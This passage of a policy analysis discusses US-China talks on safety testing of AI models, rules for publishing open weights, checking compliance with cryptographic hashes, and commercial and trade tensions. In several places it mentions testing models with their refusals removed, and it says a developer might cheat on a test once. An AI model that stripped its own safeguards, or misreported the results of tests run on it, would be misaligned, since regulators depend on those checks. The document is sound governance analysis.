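Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the closest they had come to discussing common safeguards. At the summit on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should have "minimum guardrails," though Trump told NBC that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). It is unclear whether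 officials also held the separate dialogue planned for that month.

Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent announced this the next day, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. He also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, but as a defence he recommended that American laboratories keep their lead.

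The alert channel could help with some misuse. If an American bank traced an attack to someone using Moonshot's API, Chinese officials could tell Moonshot to close the account and keep the logs. This wouldn't work if the attacker had run downloaded weights, because Moonshot would have no account to close. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

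### Agreement between governments

A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that China has a "real incentive" to support a best-practices protocol on misuse and cyberattacks, although it also wants to develop AI agents quickly. According to the contributor, Beijing fears that American companies will develop powerful hacking tools and deny China access to them, leaving Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed.

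On 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the UN Security Council that countries start with something they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Governments would then build ways to check each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. MacCarthy likewise thinks cooperation can last if the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical," and notes that the United States and China already work together against online scam centres.

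An agreement would affect published weights only if it set requirements for developers to meet before release. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, proposes such requirements as the next topic for the US-China AI dialogue. The easiest rule to agree on would probably be that no developer publishes a model that gives serious help with a biological weapon once its refusals are removed. A rule on hacking would be harder to agree on, because both governments have hackers and would not want to reveal what they consider dangerous.

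Beijing could apply such a rule to its own laboratories fairly easily. Its draft export controls would require a licence to publish the strongest models, and it could make the licence depend on the agreed test. Washington would have more trouble applying the rule, because its review is voluntary and the administration could not simply promise that Meta and Amazon would comply. Trump has also said that he won't allow strong regulation of AI.

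### Agreement between developers

Laboratories could agree on tests without waiting for Congress, but even American rivals find this difficult. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories would take part. Z.ai and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, and DeepSeek has just adopted a policy of withholding weights it considers too dangerous. But none of the leading Chinese companies has signed the EU's code of practice, and none appears to have publicly offered to take common tests with American developers. Anthropic, which has accused Chinese companies of copying its models, might also not want to share its most sensitive tests with them.

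A promise among developers is also weakest when a developer would gain the most by breaking it. A laboratory that has fallen behind could win attention by publishing the kind of model that the others had held back. Under DeepSeek's policy, such a release could also justify a lighter review of DeepSeek's own models, whereas a fixed limit in a government licence would stay the same.

On a smaller scale, developers could still warn each other about resellers and methods of attack, as US officials reportedly wanted, without revealing how they train their models. They are also better placed than diplomats to write the tests. For published weights, though, agreement between governments looks more promising, because Beijing, unlike Anthropic, can stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing them.

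### Checking compliance

Washington could more easily check whether a laboratory in Beijing had run an honest test if the model were open-weight, because anyone can download the files and repeat the test. To show that it published the same model it had tested, the laboratory could give the testers a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single number. After publication, outsiders could recalculate the code and compare the two.

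Repeating a test after a model is published comes too late to prevent its release. To check the result before release, American testers would need access to unpublished Chinese weights, and Chinese testers would expect the same access to Meta's. Neither side is likely to send its best model to the other's government. Testers could instead visit the developer's own data centre, or both governments could use a laboratory in a third country. It would be easier for each country to test its own developers' models and for the other to repeat the test after publication. A developer might get away with cheating once, but the other government would then have grounds to keep that developer's next model out of its market.

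### Whether the tests would serve commercial interests

Some of the most vocal American supporters of safety rules are companies that sell closed models, so the rules look like a way to hold back cheaper competitors. At the Security Council, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology." Roytburg observes that extensive testing and verification are easiest for a few well-funded companies. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the council that he worries more about a few companies and countries controlling AI than about powerful AI itself.

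The suspicion has some basis. In the example, the same one-month test costs the API seller $5 million and each of the two open-weight laboratories $25 million, including the cost of delay. A government could reduce that burden by testing within two weeks, paying for the tests and exempting models well behind the frontier. It should also publish the pass mark and apply it to Anthropic and Meta as well as Moonshot. An open-weight developer would still face a stricter test in practice, but the reason would be the danger of a model it can't repair after release, not an attempt to protect OpenAI's sales.

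### Trust and trade measures

The United States and China each regard the other as the obstacle to a global approach, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). American trade measures have not helped. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington announced new limits on Chinese access to chips, which took effect on the day Trump met Xi. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) criticized the removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies just before a Chinese technology conference and noted that Microsoft had offered a DeepSeek model to its own customers. Officials in Beijing could easily see a new American safety test as another trade barrier.

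American negotiators have tried to keep AI safety separate from trade, and Greer said that the September talks excluded chip controls. This protects the safety talks from some trade disputes, but it also leaves the United States with less to offer, since looser chip controls were among the things Xi most wanted. The United States could instead include access to its market in an offer. Beijing would have more reason to believe that offer if Congress and the Commerce Department let Chinese models that passed the test stay on sale, rather than banning them for being Chinese.

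### Developers in third countries

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the leading developers today. The main exception is Mistral, which is subject to EU law. The agreement would become less useful as training gets cheaper, because a laboratory in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could publish the kind of model that both governments had told their own companies to withhold. The computer scientist Ion Stoica makes a similar objection to restricting American developers alone, telling Hall that it probably wouldn't stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models.

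Conditional market access would also apply to such a laboratory, but if it earned nothing from American, European or Chinese customers, it would lose little by skipping the test. Its government might also be outside the agreement. China has started its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, but no major Western democracy belongs to it, so neither that organization nor a Western group of testing institutes covers every country.

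The United States and China could still make a dangerous release from a third country less likely. Companies that sell or rent out advanced chips could make the agreed test a condition of supply. Many smaller developers also start from weights published by others. If American and Chinese laboratories tested their models with refusals removed before release, and withheld the weights of the dangerous ones, a developer in a third country would have to build the dangerous abilities itself.
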